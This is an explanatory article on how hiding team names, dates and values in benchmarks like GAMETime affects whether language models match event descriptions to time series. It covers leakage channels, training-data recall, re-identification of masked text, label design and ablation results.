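# Hiding names, dates and numbers when testing whether language models can match text to data

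## What is a text-to-data matching test, and why hide names and numbers in it?

A text-to-data matching test measures whether a language model can pick, from several written accounts of events, the one that fits a given set of numbers. This skill could help an analyst find the news item that explains a sudden fall in a share price, or help an engineer find the fault that explains a jump in a server's workload.

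A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. The text a user gives it is called a prompt. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A time series is a sequence of values in time order, such as weekly petrol prices.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Contamination means that the training data includes test material or the facts that answer it. The model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out, in which case its score overstates its ability.

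### The GAMETime task

In *Inferring Event Descriptions from Time Series with Language Models*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2025) built a matching test called GAMETime from professional basketball and American football games. A version of the paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models*.

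The time series in GAMETime is a win probability, an estimate of a team's chance of winning that is updated after each play. The source data pairs each value with a short description of a play, such as a missed shot or a substitution. To make a question, the researchers remove a run of descriptions and leave the probabilities. In the standard version, the model receives twelve values, x₀ to x₁₁, and must find the ten events, e₁ to e₁₀, that went with them. Event eᵢ goes with the change from xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ, so a play that helps Team A should coincide with a rise in Team A's probability.

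The model chooses among four sequences of ten events. One is what happened, and the researchers drew the three wrong options, called distractors, at random from other games. Every option is a real stretch of play, so a model should not be able to reject one merely because it makes no sense as basketball.

The paper prints one of its basketball prompts. It opens with a short instruction explaining that some events are missing, and then lists Team A's win probability at steps 0 to 11:

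17.1%, 16.1%, 19.8%, 16.6%, 15.6%, 18.3%, 15.3%, 10.4%, 10.1%, 10.1%, 10.1%, 10.1%

Team B's probability is not in the prompt because it is always 100% minus Team A's. The four options follow, and the model must reply with a single letter in a fixed format.

Team A is losing, or at least likely to lose, from the start. Its chances dip by one point at step 1 and then move up and down by a few points at a time. The largest change is a fall of 4.9 points at step 7. After step 8 the line is flat. To save space, the printed version shows only the first and last event of each option:

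| First event | Last event |
|---|---|
| Team A takes a defensive rebound | Team B makes a substitution |
| Team A loses the ball | Team B misses a two-point shot |
| Team B makes a substitution | Team A makes a dunk |
| Team A makes a two-point shot | Team A misses a three-point shot |

The line is flat at step 10, which fits a substitution better than a dunk. It falls slightly at step 1, which fits a lost ball better than a rebound or a basket by Team A. These clues favour different options, so a solver also needs the eight events in between. The right option should have something bad for Team A at step 7.

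Tan and colleagues put much the same procedure into a second, longer prompt, in which they tell the model to take one change at a time, rule out the options that do not fit, and ignore movements of 0.1 to 0.4 points. Prompts that get a model to reason step by step are called chain-of-thought prompts.

The standard prompt gives no score, game clock or names. The teams are "Team A" and "Team B", and a player is only "Player from Team A" or "Player from Team B". If the prompt named the teams, a model that knew their players could look for the option containing those players and ignore the probabilities. This would be a leakage channel, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning under test. A price or date in a news report can create a similar channel when the series is a price. Masking means hiding names, dates or values in a prompt, whatever replaces them. Its aim is to make a correct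 answer depend on reading the series.

Masking does not deal with every form of contamination, since a model might have been trained on the same play-by-play record. The researchers therefore also chose games played after each model's training cutoff.

### Where the data comes from

GAMETime covers 4,200 games, 3,276 from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 924 from the National Football League (NFL). Basketball games average 460 time steps and football games 179, for a total of about 1.7 million data points. The play-by-play descriptions and win probabilities come from ESPN, an American sports broadcaster. New games are played every week of the season, so testers can keep replacing old questions with ones about games too recent to be in any current model's training data.

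Sport suits this kind of test because few things outside the recorded plays affect the result during a game, and it is usually clear which team a play helps. The link between news and prices is looser. A report may affect a price days later or not at all, and the price may move for reasons that no report mentions. When Tan and colleagues extended the test to Bitcoin prices, US trade, influenza and petrol prices, they added two earlier events to each option to allow for delayed effects.

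Most recorded events in basketball bear directly on the score, while a football team usually needs several plays to make progress, and most of those plays leave the score unchanged. Ten football events may therefore give a solver less useful information than ten basketball events. Consistent with this, longer sequences tended to raise test scores in football and lower them slightly in basketball.

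Win probability is an estimate from ESPN's proprietary model. Nobody can observe a team's true chance of winning at a given moment, because each game is played only once. Tan and colleagues checked the estimates by grouping games by their starting probability and counting how often the favoured team won. The win rates closely matched the probabilities, which supports the opening values. But the test depends on how the probability changes during a game, which this check does not cover.

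There is some reason for caution about those movements. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) invented a much simplified form of football in which the ball moves one step left or right at random on each play and the true win probability can be calculated exactly. They simulated 4,101 games, about as many as the real football record contains, and fitted a standard machine-learning model to them. Because all plays in a game share one winner, they carry less information than plays with independent outcomes would, and the model was only as accurate as one fitted to independent outcomes from half as many games. To contain the true probability 90% of the time, the error ranges had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

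Every change in the printed basketball prompt is smaller than that. The comparison is rough, because ESPN's model is different and errors in neighbouring estimates probably lean the same way and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. A matching test can also still work despite some error in the level of the series, as long as good plays raise the values and bad plays lower them. Still, a change of a point or less is weak evidence about what happened on the court.

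### Scores with the names hidden

The published evaluation covers 18 language models. Each answered 200 questions per sport, with names masked and only the win probabilities as data. The table gives the scores of seven of the models, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Basketball (NBA) | American football (NFL) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83% (166) | 75.5% (151) |
| DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 68% (136) | 43% (86) |
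| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.5% (89) | 33% (66) |
| Phi-4 14B | 43% (86) | 29.5% (59) |
| GPT-4o | 41% (82) | 29% (58) |
| LLaMA3.1 70B | 40.5% (81) | 26.5% (53) |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% (50) | 25% (50) |
| Chance level | 25% (50) | 25% (50) |

The top two, OpenAI's o1 and DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B, are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger Chinese model. Prompting models to write out their reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, also raised scores in basketball, from 41% to 53% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 76.5% for DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B.

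Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A guesser will rarely score exactly 25%, because 200 questions are only a sample. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For scores between 25% and 75%, it is about 3 to 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions and 4 to 5 points with 100, the number Tan and colleagues used for each series outside sport. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the expected value, so a model that guessed on 200 questions would usually score between 19% and 31%.

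The football scores of GPT-4o (29%), Phi-4, LLaMA3.1 and GPT-4o mini are all inside that range, so these four models may have been guessing in football. GPT-4o's 41% in basketball is far outside it.

Gaps between models need even more care, because each score has its own error. With 200 questions each, the standard error of a gap is about 5 points if the two errors are independent. The basketball scores from 40.5% to 44.5% therefore do not establish a ranking, but o1's lead of 15 points over the next model is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

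A score can also fall well below 25%, because a reply in the wrong format counts as an error. The very small Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 11 of the 200 basketball questions right, but 162 of its replies were invalid. It got 29% of the 38 valid ones right, about what guessing would give. Tan and colleagues then trained this model on correct reasoning from DS-R1-distill-Qwen-32B, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and proper format. After this training, it outperformed every other model except o1. Some of the early failures on the benchmark therefore came from not following instructions, and a small model could learn the task through training.

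Newer models have superseded all of those in the table. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark of time-series reasoning, includes a variant of the task made from GAMETime data, also with the names replaced. On this variant, GPT-5 scored 85.3% when it received the series as text and 93.3% when it also received a plot. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 86.7% with both. OpenAI's o4-mini, at a low reasoning setting, scored 58% from text alone.

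Huang, Yao and colleagues reported results on 150 NBA questions from the same benchmark in *Put the World Back* (November 2026). Sonnet-5 answered 98% correctly, GLM-5.3-Flash 97.3% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 91.3%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 68%, with a 95% interval of about 7 points either way.

These figures do not update the table because they come from a different question. The original question hides ten events and gives no score, while this one hides only one event and gives the model the plays before and after it, along with both teams' scores. Sonnet-5's 98% therefore cannot be compared with o1's 83%. If Team B's score goes up by two at the marked row, an option in which Team B makes a two-point shot is an obvious candidate, whatever the win probability does. Huang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GLM-5.3-Flash and found that in 61% to 66% of runs the answer came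 from reading off the change at that row, usually described as a change in score.

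## How can names, dates and values give the answer away?

A name, date or price can lead a model to the right account in several ways, and a change that blocks one of these leakage channels can leave another open. The invented question below, with made-up teams, players and prices, has six of them. Nothing in it is masked.

The Harbour City Gulls, basketball champions for the past three seasons, are playing the Millbrook Foxes in a play-off of several games. A betting contract pays 100 cents if the Gulls win the play-off. Its closing prices were:

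| 5 May 2025 | 6 May | 7 May | 8 May | 9 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 cents | 71 cents | 58 cents | 49 cents | 66 cents |

Which set of headlines fits these prices?

| Option | Headlines |
|---|---|
| A | 2 June: Okoro scores 40 as Tigers beat Bears. 3 June: Tigers centre fit to return. 4 June: Bears beat Tigers. |
| B | 7 May: Marsh scores 38 as Foxes beat Gulls. 8 May: Gulls captain Dray doubtful with sore ankle, contract sinks to 49 cents. 9 May: Dray plays after all as Gulls beat Foxes. |
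| C | 12 May: Comets clinch play-off against Kings. 13 May: Comets owner thanks fans. 14 May: Kings beat Comets to level play-off. |
| D | 20 April: Storm beat Pilots. 21 April: Pilots guard Rowe cleared to play. 22 April: Storm beat Pilots again. |

A contract price of 71 cents implies roughly a 71% chance of winning. The price fell by 13 cents on 7 May and by 9 cents on 8 May, then rose by 17 cents on 9 May, so a solver who reads the prices should look for two pieces of bad news followed by a piece of good news. Only option B has that pattern. The other options come from other play-offs, and each ends with a defeat for the team that would become "Team A" if the names were masked (the Tigers, the Comets or the Pilots).

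### Six ways to skip the prices

The simplest shortcut is name matching. The words "Gulls" and "Foxes" appear only in the question and in option B, so a model can match them without knowing anything about basketball. If the headlines gave only players' names, the model would need to know that Marsh plays for the Foxes, but it could have learned that long before this play-off, because most players stay with a team for many games. Tan and colleagues suggested this kind of matching as one reason real names might help a model, and most scores in their sports tests rose when they put the names back.

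Date matching and value matching work the same way. Only option B has dates that fall within the price series, and only option B mentions 49 cents, the price on 8 May. Tan and colleagues replaced the numbers in news reports with symbols such as α to prevent such matches, and scores fell in all four subject areas other than sport.

A match needs the same item in two places, so removing it from one is enough to break the match. A tester can therefore take the prices out of the headlines and leave the series intact. But a name left in the question can still help the model in other ways.

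One of these is recall of the event. Suppose the play-off was real and the model's training data included reports of it. The model might then use the names and dates to identify the play-off, recall that Dray played despite a sore ankle, and choose option B without using the prices.

An unusual number can also identify an event. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that rows of share and cryptocurrency prices used as test questions also appear, with their answers, in a training corpus called T4. In one row, Bitcoin opened at $5,247.73 on 30 April 2019 and closed at $5,350.73. A model that had learned this row might recognise the day from the opening price, even if a tester had removed the date and the word "Bitcoin".

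Reputation is a vaguer kind of memory. A model may know nothing about this play-off but know that the Gulls usually win. If a tester masked the headlines but left "Gulls" in the question, the model might choose option B because it is the only one that ends with a win for Team A. That answer is right, but if the Gulls had lost the last game, their reputation would have pointed to a wrong one. Reputation can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. It can also affect tests outside sport. For example, a model that ranks genes may favour the famous ones.

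Some evidence from finance suggests that showing a model company names can hurt its forecasts more than it helps them. Glasserman and Lin found that forecasts from anonymised company headlines did better than forecasts from the originals, even for dates in the model's training period. According to *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), general knowledge of the company seems to have distracted the model more than knowledge of the outcome helped it.

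The last channel is cues in the options alone. In option C, the Comets win the play-off and then lose a game that levels it, which is impossible. A model that detects this can discard the option without looking at the question, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. GAMETime avoids this fault because its distractors are real stretches of play. Other cues can be harder to see, such as a correct option that is longer or more precise than the rest. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) required all four options in *FinCutBench*, a set of financial questions, to match in type, units and wording.

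A model can also beat chance by learning which answer is usually right. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about monthly US interest-rate decisions, and "unchanged" was correct in 78% of months. They calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and averaged the three, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third instead of 78%.

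The table shows what stops each kind of clue from giving the answer away. "Masking numbers" here means hiding dates and values in the accounts, while the model still receives the series.

| Channel | Needs memory of training data? | Closed by using events after the cutoff? | Closed by masking names? | Closed by masking numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | No, if team names appear in the options; otherwise the model must know the players | No | Yes | No |
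| Recall of the event | Yes | Yes, if the cutoff is correct | Partly | Partly |
| Reputation | Yes, but not of this event | No | Mostly | No |
| Date matching | No | No | No | Yes |
| Value matching | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cues in the options alone | No, only general knowledge | No | No | Usually not |

A model can match names, dates and values even when the data is new. If a tester wrote the question this morning about a game played last night, the word "Gulls" would still appear in only one option. The model could also rely on a team's reputation, applying what it learned about the team in earlier seasons to the new game. Fresh data alone therefore does not make a test sound, although it does stop the model from recalling the answer, which masking does only in part.

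### How exact is the recall?

Economists have studied recall closely because they often test forecasting methods on past data. They call it look-ahead bias when remembered outcomes inflate a forecasting score.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. In the basic test, they named a statistic and a date and asked the model for the value, such as the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on a particular day. They also showed it front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine from each day, and asked when the headlines had appeared. The questions covered dates from January 1990 to February 2025.

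| What GPT-4o had to give | Measure | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly unemployment rate | Average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Monthly inflation rate | Average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Quarterly economic growth | Average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Daily S&P 500 level | Average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily change, taken from those levels | Correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
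| Year of a day's headlines | Correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Exact date of a day's headlines | Correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The earlier results would be very hard to achieve without memory, because nobody can work out an unemployment rate to within a few hundredths of a point from the name of a month. The headline test also matters for matching tests. It shows that deleting a printed date may not hide the date, since the headlines often revealed it.

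The results after the cutoff need some care because they include only 17 monthly values for unemployment and inflation, and six quarterly values for growth. The large error for the S&P 500 also partly reflects a rising market. Nearly all of it came from guesses that were too low, as one would expect from a model with out-of-date knowledge. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the index's levels on the previous two days, the error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before the cutoff. The model still got the direction of the daily change right more often before the cutoff (80.8%) than after it (54.4%). In a matching test the model always sees nearby values, so a close guess at the next value is poor evidence of recall.

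Recall was also better for well-known subjects. For months between 2014 and September 2023, GPT-4o's average error on share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. A model is therefore more likely to be able to answer from memory when a test uses famous companies or games than when it uses obscure ones.

A model may remember an outcome without using it in another task. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, looked for a connection between the two. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares rose by as much as 318%.

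The researchers then had the same model forecast share prices from news headlines. Its forecasts were more closely related to the real price changes for companies and dates where it had been readier to say "up" or "down" in the recall test. When this readiness was one standard deviation higher, the relationship was about a third stronger. The effect disappeared for 2024, after the model's training cutoff. This is evidence that recall affected the forecasts, although the headlines were not masked.

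### Which date is the cutoff?

Using later events rules out recall only if the tester knows when the model's knowledge ends. A developer's published cutoff date can be misleading. Qian and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has a published cutoff of December 2023, on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but its responses still included claims to know the answers for facts dated up to early 2023.

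This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found signs of recall in the same model up to its published cutoff. They mainly measured the model's readiness to answer, which Qian and colleagues found can extend to later dates than its accurate knowledge of economic facts. The two studies also asked about different things, and a model might remember that a share price jumped on a famous day but not an ordinary month's inflation rate.

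A matching test is at risk if the model's knowledge continues past its published cutoff date, but not if it ends earlier. Li and colleagues point out that developers define these dates differently, which makes them hard to compare. They therefore ask each model 200 questions about each month and look for the month in which accuracy reaches its lower level. A simpler precaution is to use events that happened after the model's release, provided the model has not been updated since and cannot search the web.

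### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If fresh data is not available, a tester might tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it to predict the US economic growth rate for each quarter. One of their measures counted a prediction as right if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the real figure.

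On this measure, the result depended on where the researchers put the instruction. When it appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect on its use of later knowledge. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got nine of the remaining 13 right.

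The refusals do not show that the model had stopped using what it had memorized. It may have been withholding answers it could still recall, or giving the sort of answer expected of a forecaster in 2010. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish these possibilities from the answers alone. In another experiment, they asked for the S&P 500's level on each day and told the model to use only information available by the end of the previous day. With that instruction, the average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

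Qian and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-5. They offered each possible answer twice, once with a statement that the model already knew the outcome and once with a statement that it did not. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date mostly affected how it labelled its answers. Its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

A tester also can't rely on asking a model which events it remembers and removing those from the test. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to recall facts without any instruction about dates, it answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

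### Recognising masked text

Masking cannot prevent recall if the model can work out the company or date from the remaining text, which is called re-identification. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on the opening statements of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors. They replaced names, places, dates and numbers with tags such as "name_x" and "number_a", then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

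One statement, from the American furniture company Ethan Allen, still mentioned design centres, a retail division, delayed shipments and a recent change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the first quarter of 2018. The tax change may have helped it identify the date, since the United States passed a major tax reform in December 2017.

GPT-4o named the right company for every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Across a wider sample, it named the right company for 66% of calls from large companies, 41% from medium-sized ones and 31% from small ones. It was usually worse at dates, getting the quarter and year right for 93% of Apple's calls but only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's.

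Shorter texts gave less away. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked news headlines and grouped them by company and month, with at least ten in each group. GPT-4o identified the company for 21% of groups from before its cutoff. It also did so for 29% of the 133 groups from after the cutoff, where it could not have been relying only on memory of those reports. General knowledge of what each company does was probably enough. Masking can therefore fail to stop a model from using what it knows about a company's reputation, even when the events are new.

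Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time among the largest tenth of companies, about five times the 1.4% expected from choosing at random. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the model may have mostly been guessing a company that is often in the news.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that masking fails as a safeguard. In their experiments, models could often recognise masked text, especially when it was long and about a famous company. The experiments did not measure how often recognising the text changes a model's answer to a different question, such as how the company's share price moved afterwards. A model that recognises Microsoft but not the quarter could not easily recall that price movement.

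Failure to recognise a text doesn't prove that the text is safe to use either, because a different prompt might make the model recall it. Results from other tests are mixed. *SocietyBench* (2026), which asks models to forecast how social and political events will develop, masks names and shifts dates because a model might recognise an event from either. Restoring both changed the score for yes-or-no forecasts by only 1.0 point on average.

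*MemTrial* (2026) tested models that divide money among types of investment. Hiding the dates did not remove the models' advantage in months before their cutoffs. Before its cutoff, GPT-4.1-mini outperformed an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month, but afterwards it did worse by 0.10 points. The model may have recognised the period from the remaining data, but market conditions also changed between the periods, and its method may have suited the earlier one.

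## How are team and player names replaced, and what does it do to scores?

Testers usually mask names with a program that uses a prepared list to replace each name with a label. The program is simple to write, but the list takes most of the effort because a player or team can appear under several names, and any name missing from the list stays in the text.

### Building the list

The procedure has four steps, shown here with the invented Gulls and Foxes.

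1. **Find the names.** The tester lists every player and team in the source data, with all the forms their names take. "Theo Dray" may also appear as "Dray" or "T. Dray", and the Gulls as "Harbour City" or "HCG".
2. **Assign the labels.** Every form of a name gets the same label, so all three forms of Dray's name become "Player from Team A". The tester has to know which team each player belongs to, and team rosters are a safer guide to this than the text of the plays.
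3. **Replace the names in the question and in every option.** The program should replace long forms before short ones. If it starts with "Dray", then "Theo Dray" turns into "Theo Player from Team A" and the first name survives.
4. **Scan for leftovers.** The tester searches the masked text for everything on the list, then checks the remaining capitalised words for names that were never on it.

The distractors need their own entries because they come from games between other teams. For each distractor, the tester must decide again which side becomes Team A.

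Two plays look like this before and after:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Theo Dray hits three-pointer from 25 feet (Pell assists) | Player from Team A hits three-pointer from 25 feet (Player from Team A assists) |
| Marsh enters the game for Lowe | Player from Team B enters the game for Player from Team B |

The prompts that Tan and colleagues print for GAMETime contain masked plays of both kinds, in similar words.

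American football is harder to mask because descriptions of plays often use team codes to say where the ball is. In a sample play description from Sportradar, a sports data company, a pass is "complete to NE 6", which means the 6-yard line at New England's end of the field. Masking only player names would leave New England's code in the text.

Deleting the team codes would also be a mistake, because they show which team's end of the field the ball is at. Suppose a play takes the ball from "LA 35" to "BUF 4". Yard numbers count up from each goal line to 50 in the middle, so the ball travelled 15 yards to halfway and another 46 beyond it, a total of 61. Without the codes, "from 35 to 4" looks like a movement of 31 yards. Replacing them, as in "from Team A 35 to Team B 4", hides the names but still lets a reader work out the distance.

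Short codes can also match ordinary words. New Orleans has the code NO, so a program that ignored case might turn "no gain" into "Team B gain". A safer rule is to replace a code only if it is in capitals and a number follows it.

Codes and names also differ between data providers. The Las Vegas Raiders are usually LV, but Stathead, a database of American sports statistics, calls them RAI in its play descriptions. Stathead also gives players' full names, such as Derek Carr, while Sportradar shortens first names to initials, as in "D.Mills". A list made for one provider would miss many names in the other's data. GAMETime's descriptions came from ESPN, so a list for it has to follow ESPN's spellings.

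The basketball prompts printed in the GAMETime paper contain no real names, but football questions may differ because their descriptions include field positions, which could contain team codes. If team codes did survive in the football options, they gave most models little help. Seven of the models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 25% and 33% on masked football questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, o1 scored 75.5%, so codes could have helped it. Anyone who reuses the football data should check for remaining codes by searching for capital letters followed by a number.

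### What the label should keep

A label that replaces a player's name can still show which team the player is on and whether two mentions refer to the same person. Label designs differ in which of these facts they keep.

| Label design | "Marsh enters the game for Lowe" becomes | Keeps the side? | Keeps individual identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tag | PLAYER enters the game for PLAYER | No | No |
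| Role label | Player from Team B enters the game for Player from Team B | Yes | No |
| Indexed label | Player B3 enters the game for Player B7 | Yes | Yes |
| Random string | Qzv enters the game for Wkt | No | Yes |
| Invented name | Ellis enters the game for Ward | No | Yes |

A matching test based on win probability needs to show which team made each play. A three-point shot raises Team A's chances of winning if Team A made it and lowers them if Team B did, so replacing every name with the same tag would make most plays useless as evidence. Random strings and invented names also hide the team unless the tester adds it, as in "Ellis (Team B)", or lists each team's players at the top of the prompt.

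Individual identity matters less in GAMETime, because a basket adds the same number of points whoever scores it. The masked substitution in the table sounds odd, since a player seems to replace himself, but the reader can still see that Team B made a change. That is probably enough, because Tan and colleagues tell models in their step-by-step prompt that a player entering the game does not affect the win probability.

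Role labels would not be enough for other questions. For example, an NBA player who commits a sixth foul must leave the game, but nobody can count a player's fouls from role labels. These labels also hide contradictions, such as a player taking a shot after leaving the court.

A diagram in the first version of the GAMETime paper uses indexed labels such as A1 and B3, while the printed prompts use role labels. The difference matters to anyone repeating the test, because indexed labels give a model more information.

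Indexed labels can also leak the answer if the tester numbers the players carelessly. One of GAMETime's variants shows the model some of the real events along with the probabilities. Suppose a tester numbered the players in such a question in order of appearance, and the events already shown involved A1 to A6. The right option would contain many of the same labels, while the distractors, with players from other games, would start at A7. A model could then pick the right option by matching labels, much as it might have matched names. To prevent this, the tester can give each distractor's players labels from the same range as the real ones.

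Numbering players by their place on the team sheet causes a subtler problem, because the numbers can give an unintended clue to the stage of the game. If the starting players are always A1 to A5, then A12 is a reserve. Coaches often bring on reserves once the result is no longer in doubt, which is also when the win probability goes flat.

Random strings avoid that problem because they have no order, but they are awkward to read. Language models also process text in short chunks, so an unfamiliar string may take up several chunks and be easier to confuse with another. Invented names read more naturally, but a tester has to check them against real rosters, since an invented "Ellis" might match a real player. Even a name that belongs to no player may suggest a nationality or a sex.

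### Changing the labels between questions

Numbered labels were in use well before current language models, for example in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015). The paper made a large reading test from articles on the CNN and *Daily Mail* websites, each published with short summary points. In each question, one name was missing from a summary point, and a system had to fill the gap with a name from the article.

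Many gaps were easy to fill without reading the article. For example, one *Daily Mail* headline was about a bra that "helps you beat breast X", and a program that had only counted which words tend to follow one another would answer "cancer".

Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a numbered marker. They used software that works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, so that "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" would both become, for example, "ent212". They also shuffled the markers every time a system received an article. Without the shuffling, "ent212" could have become another name for Clarkson, because a system might have seen it in hundreds of articles about him during training and learned that ent212 presents a car programme.

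Most models that take a test like GAMETime see each question separately and learn nothing from one to the next, so they cannot learn what to expect from a team or player with a fixed label. They can learn this if testers train them on similar questions, as Tan and colleagues did with 7,500 questions per sport, or put several questions in one prompt. New models can also learn it if a published benchmark ends up in their training data. Reshuffling the labels takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

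Role labels keep a model from learning about individual players across games, but it can still learn about "Team A". If Team A were always the home team, a model trained on the questions could learn that Team A tends to win, since home teams win more often than not. A tester can prevent this by tossing a coin for each game to decide whether to swap the teams. If they are swapped, the program exchanges the labels "A" and "B" throughout and replaces each probability x with 100 − x, which leaves the question just as hard.

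Replacement can also damage a test. For *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 of the CNN questions by hand. In eight, the software had made a serious mistake about which expressions referred to the same person or thing. If it gives one person two markers, for instance, the article may no longer contain the fact needed to answer the question. Another 17 questions were too ambiguous or difficult for a person to answer with confidence. Chen and colleagues concluded that a system could not be expected to score much above 75%, and their own scored about 73%.

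They also found that the masked questions required less reasoning than one might expect. For 54 of the 100 questions, the answer was in a sentence that repeated or paraphrased the question, and only two required combining several sentences. The markers stopped systems from answering with general knowledge, but a system could still do well by looking for similar wording.

Replacement errors should be less common in sports data, because a tester can look up who played in a game. Hermann and colleagues had to rely on software to recognise people in news articles.

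### What happened when the names came back

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of masking by running an ablation, a rerun of a test with one ingredient changed. They put the real names back and gave each model 200 questions per sport. To save computing time they left out the reasoning models, along with models that had done no better than guessing. The results for the seven that remained were:

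| Model | Basketball, masked | Basketball, named | Change in points | Football, masked | Football, named | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 55% | +14 | 29% | 71% | +42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 43.5% | +18.5 | 25% | 33.5% | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.5% | 41% | +4.5 | 30.5% | 52% | +21.5 |
| LLaMA3.1 70B | 40.5% | 51% | +10.5 | 26.5% | 65.5% | +39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.5% | 50% | +5.5 | 33% | 40.5% | +7.5 |
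| Phi-4 14B | 43% | 42.5% | −0.5 | 29.5% | 43.5% | +14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.5% | 48% | +20.5 | 28.5% | 63.5% | +35 |
| Average | 36.9% | 47.3% | +10.4 | 28.9% | 52.8% | +23.9 |

Tan and colleagues report average gains of 33.2% in basketball and 84.2% in football. To get these relative changes, they divided each model's gain by its masked score and averaged the seven results. GPT-4o mini's rise from 25% to 43.5% in basketball therefore counts as a 74% gain, although it is 18.5 percentage points. This method gives most weight to models with low masked scores. In percentage points, the average gains were about 10 in basketball and 24 in football.

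The standard error is about 5 points, so a change of less than 10 points could be due to the choice of questions. (The error would probably be smaller if both runs used the same questions.) The changes are this small for Phi-4 and the two larger Qwen models in basketball, and for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 32B in football. The gains of 35 points or more are far too large to be due to the choice of questions.

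The football results are the clearest evidence that names can account for most of a model's score above chance. The seven models averaged about 4 points above chance with names masked and about 28 with names restored, so roughly six-sevenths of their apparent skill depended on the names. In basketball, the share was a little under half. A tester using only the named football questions might have concluded that GPT-4o was good at connecting plays with probabilities, but its masked score was hardly distinguishable from guessing.

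Names also changed which models scored best. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest masked score of the seven in both sports, but GPT-4o led in both when names were restored. In football, restoring names also put Qwen2.5 14B ahead of the 32B and 72B models from the same family. The smallest of the three probably didn't have the most information about football players, so it may have had a stronger tendency to use the names.

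A rough calculation suggests how often the names settled the matter. Suppose they let a model answer a share m of the questions correctly, and it does as well as before on the rest. If M is its masked score and N its named score, then N = m + (1 − m)M, and so:

m = (N − M) / (1 − M)

For GPT-4o, m is about 24% in basketball and 59% in football. The calculation assumes that names never mislead a model, but the name of a player who changed teams after the training cutoff, for example, could lead it to the wrong option.

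A solver who knew the teams' players could score well above even 59%, recognising the right option nearly every time, because most of the ten events in an option contain at least one name. The models in this ablation had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the names in writing. Newer reasoning models could check each name against a team's roster, so they might gain much more from unmasked names than these models did.

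The larger gain in football has several possible explanations. The models did poorly on the masked football questions, which left more room for improvement. The description of a football play may also name more people, such as a passer, a receiver and a tackler, than that of a basketball play. And if the restored text included team codes in the field positions, a model that knew Buffalo was playing could have looked for "BUF" without knowing any of the players.

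The gains more likely came from name matching than from recall, because the games took place after the models' training cutoffs. Reputation may also have contributed. Some of the improvement might be legitimate, since real names let a model follow individual players, which role labels prevent.

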